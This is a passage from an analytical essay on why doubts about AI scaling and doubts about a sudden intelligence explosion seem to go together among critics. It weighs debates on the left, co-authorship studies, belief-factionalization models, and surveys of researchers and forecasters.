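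Kagan-Kans compares this to climate denial, in which people treat a true but deflating fact (carbon dioxide is only 0.04% of the atmosphere) as proof that nothing important is happening. He also thinks leftist writing about jobs contradicts itself when it says bosses are replacing workers with a machine that can't do the work. That is less contradictory than he suggests, since managers can buy technology that doesn't work. He grants that the technology industry lost credibility by promoting cryptocurrency, and that politicians such as Bernie Sanders take AI seriously.

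His evidence is a set of quotations, and he doesn't count how many articles say otherwise. Nearly all the quotations are about what language models can do, and hardly any are about takeoff. The closest is *n+1*'s prediction that the technology would stop improving. So even if he is right about the left, he has mostly shown that scaling skepticism spread there.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns that have stopped data centers, state laws, and the popular strikes of 2023, in which actors and screenwriters demanded protection from AI. He credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on labor, energy use and artists' rights, but says AI executives helped by announcing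 that they meant to automate everyone's job. Merchant calls Transformer an effective altruist newsletter and suspects that the charge of ignorance is meant to change the terms of the debate.

Merchant's own criticism of AI is mainly about power at work. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses his view that bosses use AI, as they have used earlier technologies, as leverage to deskill and destabilize workers. Kagan-Kans's complaint is mostly about whether left-wing intellectuals understand the technology, and Merchant's reply is mostly about whether the left is persuading the public, so both could be right. Some of the public concern that Merchant counts as a success may depend on people thinking that AI works. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, says constituents come to him worried about what AI can do.

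Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, finds Merchant persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, so she is criticizing her own allies. She says anyone in this work has to admit the dismissive view is widespread, and her testimony supports Kagan-Kans better than his own quotations do. In her view, it makes no political difference whether AGI is near, because AI is already reshaping society. She thinks the left is gaining ground mainly because the industry behaves so badly, and that talk of "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" doesn't move ordinary people. She also complains that AI safety groups have more money than hers and save their harshest criticism for the left.

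### The move to industry

Kagan-Kans gives a further reason why left-wing readers hear mostly from skeptics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told him that the researchers who most expect rapid progress have disproportionately gone to industry, partly because they need its computing power. (Many of them also fear that progress.) The academics who remain are more skeptical on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Peer review adds to the effect, since a paper about a model often appears after a better model has replaced it.

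The selection explanation applies here, but it may explain less than it seems to. Suppose that, among 1,000 researchers, half doubt scaling and half, independently, doubt a sudden takeoff. Suppose also that each doubt doubles a person's chance of staying in academia.

| | Researchers | Chance of staying | Remain in academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both doubts** | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| **Only doubt about scaling** | 250 | 40% | 100 |
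| **Only doubt about a sudden takeoff** | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| **Neither doubt** | 250 | 20% | 50 |

People with both doubts now make up 44% of academics, compared with 25% of the whole field, so a journalist who phones universities will often reach them. But two-thirds of takeoff skeptics in academia doubt scaling, and so do two-thirds of other academics. The departures made the combination more common without making people who hold one doubt more likely to hold the other. If the doubts do go together among academics, departures of this kind can't explain why. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is also an informed observer's impression, and he gives no figures for who left.

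### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained safety or ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. They labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined people from the same field, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random.

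The separation is real, but the figure probably exaggerates it. A joint paper counts toward each co-author's label, so co-authors tend to get the same label even if they have no preference for their own field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this effect.

About half of the 4,564 authors had published on both safety and ethics, but the 83.1% figure for links within a field does not seem to count them as a separate group. The study reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their field. For each link between the fields, that implies 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field. These numbers fit only if everyone counted is classed as either a safety or an ethics researcher, so the study must have left out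 the authors with mixed records or assigned them to a side.

Another of its measures shows a smaller gap. A safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled.

Two fields can work separately without being opponents, as cardiologists and dermatologists usually do. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for conflict in 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined their concerns, and the researchers checked 272 of the scores themselves. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

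Only 32 papers aimed to discredit the other field, 26 from ethics (1.48% of ethics papers) and 6 from safety (0.34% of safety papers). Another 59 aimed to bring the two fields together. The quarrels of 2023 therefore give a misleading picture of ordinary research, in which most people ignore the other field. Neither study covers social media, where much of the arguing happens, or includes a survey of researchers' beliefs about scaling or takeoff.

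### Cooperation, and the cost of dissent

People from opposing camps have signed joint statements since 2023. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed one against AI harms that year, VentureBeat reported. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, said at the time that present harms and uncertain future dangers both deserved urgent attention.

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, held a meeting in New Orleans for people from what it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum. Bracy had never met 97% of the participants, who included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had died after using chatbots. Over two days they wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which combines opposition to corporate power with protection of the family.

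In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary. All 1,134 signers, including Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the letter succeeded partly because it asked for preparation without calling for a slowdown yet, and didn't spell out the existential threats. People could therefore sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks, and a takeoff skeptic could have signed it as a precaution.

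Some evidence suggests that people are attacked for taking AI seriously in front of a hostile audience. Kagan-Kans reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, announced that he would post less on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there was so fraught. A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him "off the goddamn earth too". Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. His case is closer to dissent from one's own side than Mollick's is, because he has spent decades discussing advanced AI in left-leaning intellectual circles.

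Both stories come from a persuasive essay, and Bracy, who criticized her allies in public, didn't report being punished for it. Gebru suffered far more from her dispute with Google, but she was a critic of language models and the pressure came from her employer. These cases don't show how many people kept quiet.

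## How can taking sides make separate beliefs go together?

If people trust their allies' evidence more than their opponents', a group can come to share several unrelated beliefs, even when everyone is honestly looking for the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) showed this with a computer model in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*. They started from a puzzle about American politics. Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk and that legal marijuana would be an unacceptable danger to society. A libertarian outlook might explain the first two views, but it fits poorly with the third.

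The model isn't about AI, and neither is its main rival, so applying them to scaling and takeoff takes some guesswork.

### Trusting people who already agree with you

The model simulates a group of people, or agents, over many rounds.

1. Each agent has to choose between two options. Imagine doctors with two pills for the same illness. Everyone knows that pill A works half the time. Pill B works slightly more or slightly less often, and the doctors don't know which. In fact, B is better.
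2. Each agent starts with a random credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. Agents who favor B prescribe it several times and report the results. Agents who favor A prescribe A, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Everyone hears every report and revises their credence.
4. The agents do all this for a second pair of pills too, for an unrelated illness.

If the agents trust each other completely, they always end up agreeing. They sometimes agree on the wrong pill, because once everyone has given up on B, nobody tests it again.

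Weatherall and O'Connor then made the agents suspicious of people who think differently. When an agent hears a report, this rule determines how far to believe it:

Pf(E) = max(1 − d·m·(1 − Pi(E)), 0)

- E is the result that someone else reports.
- Pi(E) is the probability that the listener gave to that result before hearing the report.
- Pf(E) is the probability, after hearing the report, that the result really occurred.
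- d is the distance between the two agents' beliefs. If they differ by x on one question and by y on the other, d = √(x² + y²), so it runs from 0 to about 1.41.
- m is the strength of mistrust. At m = 0, everyone believes every report.

The "max" only stops the probability from falling below zero.

Suppose the listener thought the result was 75% likely beforehand, and m = 2. If the report comes from someone at a distance of 0.2, the listener then believes the result with probability 1 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.9. If it comes from someone at a distance of 1, the probability is 1 − 1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the report makes the result seem less likely than it did before.

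The listener then revises their opinion of pill B with Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. It averages the credences the listener would have if the result were real and if it weren't, weighted by Pf(E) and 1 − Pf(E). Say the listener starts at 0.50, and would go to 0.60 if the result were certainly real and to 0.20 if it were certainly not. The favorable report from nearby raises their credence to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. The same report from far away lowers it to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40.

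The turning point is where d × m = 1, because Pf(E) then equals Pi(E) whatever the result was. At m = 2, agents learn from anyone within a distance of 0.5 and move away from anyone farther off. People may not actually react this way, so Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which agents ignore reports from beyond the turning point, and factions still formed.

### A community that has already split

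In the simplest version, the agents have already made up their minds on one question. Suppose the question is whether AI companies are sincere when they warn that their own products could be dangerous. Half the agents are certain that the companies are sincere, and half are certain that the warnings are advertising. None of the agents has a settled view yet on whether scaling will lead to AGI.

The camps are already at least 1 apart before anyone mentions scaling. If m is 1, no report about scaling can persuade anyone in the other camp. Members of the same camp can still learn from each other, because they agree about sincerity and can't differ by more than 1 on scaling. So each camp works out its own answer. If the answers differ, you could predict someone's view of scaling from their view of the companies' sincerity, even though no agent treated either belief as a reason for the other.

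With milder mistrust (m = 0.8), people from opposite camps still learn from each other unless they differ by more than 0.75 on scaling. With stronger mistrust (m = 2), even two people who agree about sincerity stop listening to each other once they differ by more than 0.5 on scaling, so each camp can itself split. The community can then end up in four groups, one for each combination of beliefs, and the correlation between the beliefs falls. Weatherall and O'Connor observed this drop when m went above 1. The beliefs therefore tend to be most strongly correlated at moderate levels of mistrust.

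Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. In their baseline simulations, agents judged each other on one question at a time. When the agents' trust depended on both questions, their beliefs were always more strongly correlated than in the baseline. This was also true when the agents started with no settled view on either question. With three questions, the increase was usually smaller.

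Which camp ended up with which belief was random. In some runs, the camp that distrusts the companies would come to doubt scaling, and in others to believe in it. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore ignored the sign of the correlation and measured only its strength.

Mistrust also made the agents less accurate. As m rose, more of them ended up preferring the worse pill, and in runs with lasting disagreement the share approached half. Only agents who favor B test it, so those who wrongly favor A are ignoring the people who could correct them. But a little mistrust made the group slightly more accurate than none, apparently because slower learning kept the agents from abandoning B after a few unlucky results.

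### How well does this fit the argument about AI?

The part of the model about who does the testing fits AI quite well. Training a large model is expensive, so most of the evidence about scaling comes from companies that already expect it to work. A skeptic who distrusts these companies has little other evidence to use. But the agents in the model always report honestly, while AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that mistrust can protect a community when some of its members are spreading falsehoods. So the loss of accuracy in the model doesn't show that distrusting AI companies is a mistake.

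The model fits takeoff less well because nobody can test a takeoff repeatedly, the way a doctor can prescribe a pill fifty times and count the recoveries. An older model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which Weatherall and O'Connor describe, may fit better. Axelrod simulated villages, each with a list of cultural traits. Neighboring villages copy traits from each other, and are more likely to do so the more traits they already share. Over time, whole regions come to share the same set of traits, even though the traits are unrelated. Views about takeoff could spread in this way among colleagues who already agree about facial recognition and copyright, without anyone examining any evidence.

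The result also depends on how people decide whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents judge each other by how far apart their beliefs are overall, so every additional question can add to their distrust. If they looked only at the question they agreed on most, additional questions would bring them together. A critic of AI hype and an AI-risk proponent might then listen to each other because both want independent audits. Weatherall and O'Connor present their work as showing how factions could form, and say that factions can also have a common cause.

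The pairing of beliefs about AI doesn't seem arbitrary, so a common cause looks likely. AI companies say that their products are powerful and will soon be much more so. It would be surprising if the people who trust those companies least were the most convinced. In the model, that outcome would be just as likely as the opposite.

### A premise that connects the questions

Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, produced factions without any mistrust. The agents all see the same evidence, reason perfectly, and agree about how each question bears on the others. They differ only in how probable they found a few basic claims at the start.

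One of Freeborn's examples is a barometer that reads low. If the barometer works, the air pressure is probably low. If it systematically gives the wrong reading, the pressure is probably not low. In Freeborn's numbers, a low reading has a probability of 0.9 if the pressure is low and the barometer works, or if the pressure isn't low and the barometer is wrong. In the other two cases, the probability is 0.1. Suppose two people both think there is an even chance that the pressure is low, but one is 80% confident that the barometer works and the other is only 20% confident. After seeing the low reading, the first becomes 74% confident that the pressure is low, and the second drops to 26%. In Freeborn's simulation of 40 agents, the agents gathered into two clusters, one accepting both that the pressure was low and that the barometer worked, and the other rejecting both.

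The premise that intelligence is not one quantity that can be scaled up could play the same role in the argument about AI as the barometer. Suppose a language model sets a new record in mathematics. If intelligence is a single quantity, the record is evidence that the model has more of it. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, the record may be evidence that the laboratory concentrated on mathematics and neglected the other skills that AGI needs. The table gives invented probabilities for the record in each case.

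| | If scaling will reach AGI | If scaling won't reach AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence is one quantity** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Intelligence is not one quantity** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ana and Ben both give scaling a 50% chance of reaching AGI, and both accept every number in the table. Ana thinks the premise is 10% likely, and Ben thinks it is 90% likely. When they hear about the record, Ana's confidence in scaling rises to 64% and Ben's falls to 43%.

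Next they hear that a model has sped up AI research. Ana takes this as a sign that AI will soon be able to do all of the research, while Ben thinks AI has automated the easy part and the hard part will now limit progress. If the same four probabilities apply here, Ana's probability of a sudden takeoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.65 and Ben's falls to about 0.44. They began with identical views on both questions, and Ben is now the more skeptical on both, though neither of them has made a mistake or ignored the evidence.

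The two camps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which draw opposite conclusions from the same adoption figures, may be reasoning in this way.

Freeborn also argues that if the beliefs of such agents move apart overall, the agents should expect those beliefs to become more correlated. This is because they all agree about how the claims fit together, so each new fact makes some combinations of beliefs hard to hold. After the low reading, for example, it is hard to believe both that the barometer works and that the pressure is high. The agents should expect this increase only on average, and surprising evidence could still have the opposite effect.

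In Freeborn's account, more evidence of the same kind may not lead people to agree. Another record in mathematics would make Ana and Ben disagree more. To agree, they would need evidence about the premise itself, such as evidence on whether AI systems that improve at one kind of task usually improve at unrelated ones.

Of the well-known critics, Bender is the most likely to reason as Ben does. Chollet is a counterexample, because he kept objecting to language models after he stopped denying that general intelligence exists.

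Distrust of AI companies could be a premise of this kind. Freeborn mentions that people who consider scientists unreliable have a reason to doubt both vaccines and climate change. Likewise, much of the evidence that scaling works, and that AI is speeding up AI research, comes from inside the companies, so someone who doesn't believe them has much less reason to accept either claim. This person looks just like a member of a hostile camp in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. We could tell the two apart by how they respond to evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word. Someone who distrusts only the companies should accept a proof that any computer can check, or a test that university researchers ran on a public model. Someone who distrusts a whole camp will doubt those researchers too if they turn out to be associated with it.

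### Beliefs that help one's allies

The agents in both models want to know the truth. *Strange Bedfellows* (Pinsof, Sears and Haselton, 2023) proposes that political beliefs often serve a different purpose, to win support for one's allies. According to its alliance theory, belief systems come from people's alliances and rivalries rather than from deep values such as equality or respect for authority. People defend their allies with whatever moral principle suits the occasion, so their principles often contradict each other and change when their alliances change.

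Exploring the Problem Space's *Are Political Beliefs the Accidental Byproduct of Political Alliances* quotes some of the article's examples. American liberals tend to think it unfair for chief executives to make millions of dollars a year but fair for film stars. American conservatives tend to support free political expression at work, except when athletes kneel during the national anthem.

*Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology* (Pinsof, 2018) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which people choose allies who resemble them, have the same friends and enemies, or can help them reach their goals. A common enemy can unite people who are otherwise very different. People then argue on their allies' behalf by excusing the wrongs their allies have done, exaggerating the wrongs done to them, and attributing their successes to merit and their failures to circumstances.

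Pinsof cites experiments in which this happened with very little prompting. In one, people read a story about one person wronging another and then retold it. Those asked to identify with the wrongdoer played down the harm, and those asked to identify with the victim exaggerated it. In others, people judged a stranger's bad behavior more leniently after learning that the stranger shared their birthday, or after the researchers put them both in the same arbitrary group.

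We can easily construct such an account for critics of AI. Suppose a researcher's allies are people whom AI has harmed, and her rivals are AI companies and the donors who fund work on extinction risk. The claim that scaling works helps the companies raise money, and the claim that a sudden takeoff is possible helps the donors attract attention and talent, so she weakens both rivals by doubting both claims. A similar account is possible for AI-risk proponents, who need people to think that AI will soon be very powerful. Believing in scaling and believing in a sudden takeoff both help their cause.

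The ease of this explanation is also a weakness. Sacks doubts a sudden takeoff and uses the doubt to argue against regulation, while Schneier and Sanders use a similar doubt to argue for it. If the same belief can serve opposite sides, we can't predict whether someone will hold it from the side they are on. To support alliance theory, we would need evidence of the inconsistency that Pinsof and colleagues describe. For example, a critic might demand proof of forecasts about extinction but accept equally speculative forecasts about jobs. An AI-risk proponent might believe a company's figures when they show rapid progress but dismiss them when they show that a model is safe. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation. The company may have more reason to lie about safety than about progress, for instance.

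Pliskin (2023), in *The Full Equation*, argues that inconsistency is weak evidence for alliance theory, because people are inconsistent about nearly everything. In a large European survey, 64% of respondents rated their trust in scientists above the midpoint of the scale. Yet in a set of questions about Covid-19, only 34% of the same respondents disagreed that scientists manipulate, fabricate or suppress evidence to deceive the public. This inconsistency doesn't show that trust in science has no effect on what Europeans believe.

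Pliskin also points out that the evidence for alliance theory comes entirely from the United States, where only two parties have a real chance of winning and people who disagree about much have to join forces. Where small groups can succeed alone, they have less need to compromise. The debate about AI has at least three camps, and a researcher can publish without belonging to any of them, so researchers may feel less pressure to adopt an ally's beliefs than people in American politics do.

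Another objection is that beliefs may come before alliances. Pliskin cites research in which people choose partners who already share their beliefs. Bender and Gebru, for example, had doubts about language models before their quarrel with Google rallied people around them, and those doubts may have helped create the alliance. Bender and Gebru's later views about takeoff could still have come from the alliance.

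### Telling alliances from worldviews

Brandt and Cassario, in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, explain why it is so hard to decide between these accounts. They ask why people dislike certain groups, and they set out three possible chains of cause and effect:

- People with similar values become allies, and the alliances determine whom they dislike.
- The alliances come first. They cause the dislike, and people then adopt values that justify it.
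- The clash of values causes the dislike directly, and it also makes people rivals.

In all three cases, values, alliances and dislike will go together, so a correlation among them can't tell us which is right.

Brandt and Cassario looked for cases in which values and alliances lead to different predictions. They used a 2016 national survey in which Americans rated how warmly they felt toward 16 groups, including feminists, the police, labor unions and rich people. For each group, they measured how strongly a respondent's party predicted dislike. They then tried to predict these 16 numbers in two ways. To measure values, they used ratings of how liberal or conservative each group seems. To measure alliances, they used the share of the group's votes that went to Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton.

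Both measures predicted hostility about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, but they failed for different groups. People see Muslims as fairly conservative, so we would expect more hostility from Democrats. Republicans are more hostile, however, which fits the way Muslims vote. Rich people also seem conservative but mostly voted for Clinton, and perceived values predicted hostility toward them better than voting did. When Brandt and Cassario put both measures into one analysis, each explained some hostility that the other didn't.

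This is some evidence that values and alliances both matter. But 16 groups is a small sample, and the study is about disliking groups rather than believing factual claims. Respondents may also have guessed a group's values from its allies, or its allies from its values. Brandt and Cassario recommend experiments that change what people know about a group's alliances while leaving its values the same. They cite one in which voters usually chose candidates by ideology rather than party.

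A similar experiment could test whether alliances link the two doubts about AI. Researchers could show everyone the same argument that language models will never reach AGI. Half the participants would read that it came from an AI ethics researcher, and half that it came from someone who fears extinction. Then everyone would say how likely they think a sudden takeoff is. If the answers depended on the supposed author, alliances would explain part of the link.

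People are useful for testing alliance theory when their own theories about AI suggest one view of takeoff and their allies hold another. Byrnes shares LeCun's main complaint about language models but sides with the AI-risk proponents, and he expects a sudden takeoff, as alliance theory would predict. But he also has a long technical argument for expecting one, so either his alliances or his own reasoning could explain his view.

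### What each explanation predicts

If a shared premise explains why the two doubts go together, the link between them should disappear among people who agree about the premise. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think that intelligence is not one quantity. In that half, 80% doubt scaling and 80% doubt a sudden takeoff. In the other half, 30% doubt scaling and 30% doubt a sudden takeoff. Within each half, the two doubts are independent. In the whole group, 66% of the scaling skeptics doubt a sudden takeoff, compared with 41% of everyone else. But among researchers who accept the premise, 80% doubt a sudden takeoff whether or not they doubt scaling.

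Passing this test would not rule out alliances. As in Brandt and Cassario's second chain, people might adopt the premise because their allies hold it, and then come to both doubts from the premise. The two doubts would still no longer go together among people who agree about the premise, even though taking sides had started the process. Failing the test would not be decisive either, because a survey question may measure the premise badly.

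Comparing communities avoids part of this problem. If the two doubts follow from a premise, they should go together in the same way wherever people disagree about that premise, including in countries where AI companies have different allies and opponents. If the doubts depend on alliances, they should stop going together when the alliances change.

The order in which people change their minds also helps show whether their beliefs are linked by taking sides or by a shared premise. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, someone who comes to agree with the other camp about scaling moves closer to it, starts to believe more of its evidence, and may later change their mind about takeoff too. Someone who gives up a premise that supports both beliefs has reason to reconsider them at the same time.

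The table also includes separate grounds and selection. For selection, the assumption is that groups and audiences filter out people with mixed views, because optimists leaving universities could not by itself link the two doubts.

| Explanation | Among people who agree about the premise | Across periods and communities | When someone changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate grounds** | Agreement makes no difference | Each doubt rises and falls with its own evidence | They revise one doubt and keep the other, unless the same news bears on both |
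| **Shared premise** (Freeborn) | The bundle disappears | The doubts pair up the same way wherever people disagree about the premise | They reconsider both doubts together if they give up the premise |
| **Alliance, through mistrust** (Weatherall and O'Connor) | The bundle remains | The doubts may pair up the opposite way in a community with a different history | They revise one doubt, come to trust the other camp more, and may then revise the other |
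| **Alliance, through support for allies** (Pinsof and colleagues) | The bundle remains, unless people adopt the premise to suit their allies | The bundle changes when alliances change | They revise both when they change sides, even without new evidence |
| **Selection** | The bundle remains among the people who get heard | The bundle is strong among prominent critics and weak in the field as a whole | They revise one doubt, keep the other, and leave the group or lose their audience |

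## Do surveys show that the two doubts go together?

No published survey seems to show whether people who doubt scaling are more likely than others to doubt a sudden takeoff. Both doubts are common among AI researchers, but the surveys that measure one hardly cover the other. A set of 25 interviews came closest to measuring both in the same people, but the interviewers didn't report how people's answers on the two were related.

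### Surveys about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about two-thirds from academics and a fifth from corporate researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling existing approaches would produce AGI.

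Fewer than 475 people probably answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If people with strong doubts about AGI were more likely to answer the questions about it, 76% is too high. The wording also doesn't clearly separate the narrow and wide claims about scaling. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI through better training, rather than greater size, could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

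Among those who chose the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. So Marcus's support for symbolic techniques is common, at least among people who mostly do work related to reasoning.

A smaller survey came closer to the wide claim. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. The average rating for that statement was 3.57 among safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 in industry.

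Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A respondent might therefore disagree with the statement even while expecting language models to match most professionals.

The figure for safety researchers is also very fragile. Field's percentages for each career imply that only about eight safety researchers took part, and their average ratings are consistent with seven people answering. With seven people, one switching from 5 to 1 would lower the average from 3.57 to 3.00. Most of them came from one fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The low averages in the other two groups are better evidence that doubt about existing methods is widespread, although with a 10% response rate, self-selection could have skewed them considerably.

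Field also looked for beliefs that go together and found two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

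These clusters are good evidence that beliefs about AI tend to go together, but not that these two doubts do. None of the nine statements concerned the speed of a takeoff. The closest was about turning AI off, but a person could reject it and still expect a gradual takeoff, since people might come to depend on a system long before it became dangerous.

The statement about existing paradigms is not among the five in Field's network of the strongest correlations, but its absence doesn't show that scaling skepticism has little to do with a person's other views. The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about isn't in the network either, and Field calls it highly correlated with other beliefs.

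### Surveys about an intelligence explosion

The research group AI Impacts has asked about takeoff in several large surveys of AI researchers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at leading AI venues. Each person received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and only about 300 people answered each.

One question presented an argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, it could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

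Respondents answered the other two questions on the assumption that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent then gave a 20% chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of technological progress within two years, and 80% within thirty. The median chance given for machines vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

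This last result is the best measure of takeoff skepticism in any of the surveys. A takeoff that lasts days to months would end well within two years, so at least half of the respondents should give it no more than a 10% chance. Because the question assumes human-level AI, the answers also don't just reflect doubt about whether AGI will arrive.

The answers have hardly changed over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports that 29% of respondents thought the explosion argument was probably right and 50% thought it was probably wrong. The two-year medians for the other questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, the date by which researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

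So researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner without becoming more inclined to expect a sudden takeoff. This is mild evidence that the two doubts have separate grounds. If both rested on one premise about the nature of intelligence, a year of surprising progress should have weakened both. However, people can expect AGI sooner without changing their minds about which methods will get there. The medians could also hide people who moved in opposite directions.

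AI Impacts' published results include no question about whether existing methods will be enough for AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, doesn't compare views about an intelligence explosion with views about timing in its main results. Anyone could make that comparison, because the anonymized answers are public. About 62% of respondents in 2023 received the question about when machines would outperform people at every task. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, roughly 175 to 185 people answered both that question and any given one of the three on an explosion. Their answers would show whether people who expect AGI late also doubt a sudden takeoff, but not whether scaling skeptics do.

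### What the totals leave open

Most AI researchers doubt scaling, and many doubt an intelligence explosion. These two results don't show that the doubts go together, because two common beliefs will often occur in the same person by chance.

Suppose a single group of 100 people matched both surveys, with 76 doubting scaling and 47 doubting the explosion argument. Those totals would fit any of these three cases.

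| How the doubts are related | People with both doubts | Scaling skeptics who doubt an explosion | Everyone else who doubts an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 23 | 30% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 36 | 47% | 47% |
| As linked as possible | 47 | 62% | 0% |

In the top row, 23 people, nearly a quarter of the group, hold both doubts, even though people who doubt scaling are much less likely than the others to doubt an explosion. A journalist who interviewed only those 23 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two doubts go together.

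### Forecasters who tried to settle their differences

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement about AI among 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder or by people in effective altruism. For eight weeks, the two sides read, argued and made forecasts.

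Neither group's forecast moved much. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The organizers also asked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best cruxes that would be answered by 2030 concerned tests of whether AI could act autonomously. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

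The organizers concluded that the disagreement came partly from broader beliefs about the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

The assumption that the world changes slowly is an obvious reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. It's a much weaker reason to doubt scaling, because it concerns the speed of change and not the kind of machine that causes it. Someone could assume slow change and still expect language models to reach AGI in 2080. As a shared premise, the assumption would do more to explain why takeoff skeptics expect AGI late than why they think language models are a dead end.

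Another finding bears on the alliance explanation. For both sides, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers suggested that people may defer to those around them, or may reason that peers whose judgment they trust would change their minds only because of surprising new evidence. They thought the second reading was more likely but left distinguishing the two to future work.

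Even on the second reading, beliefs could spread together. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents form factions without deferring to anyone, just by trusting reports from like-minded agents more. An experiment could distinguish the two readings by giving everyone the same new evidence and telling only half of them what their peers had concluded from it. If people followed their peers even after seeing everything the peers had seen, deference would be the better explanation.

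### Forecasts of faster AI research

The institute later worked with METR on a pilot study of what would happen if AI took over AI research. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

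The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The participants then had to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. So the superforecasters' extra doubt about acceleration seems to have come mainly from doubt that AI would become that capable.

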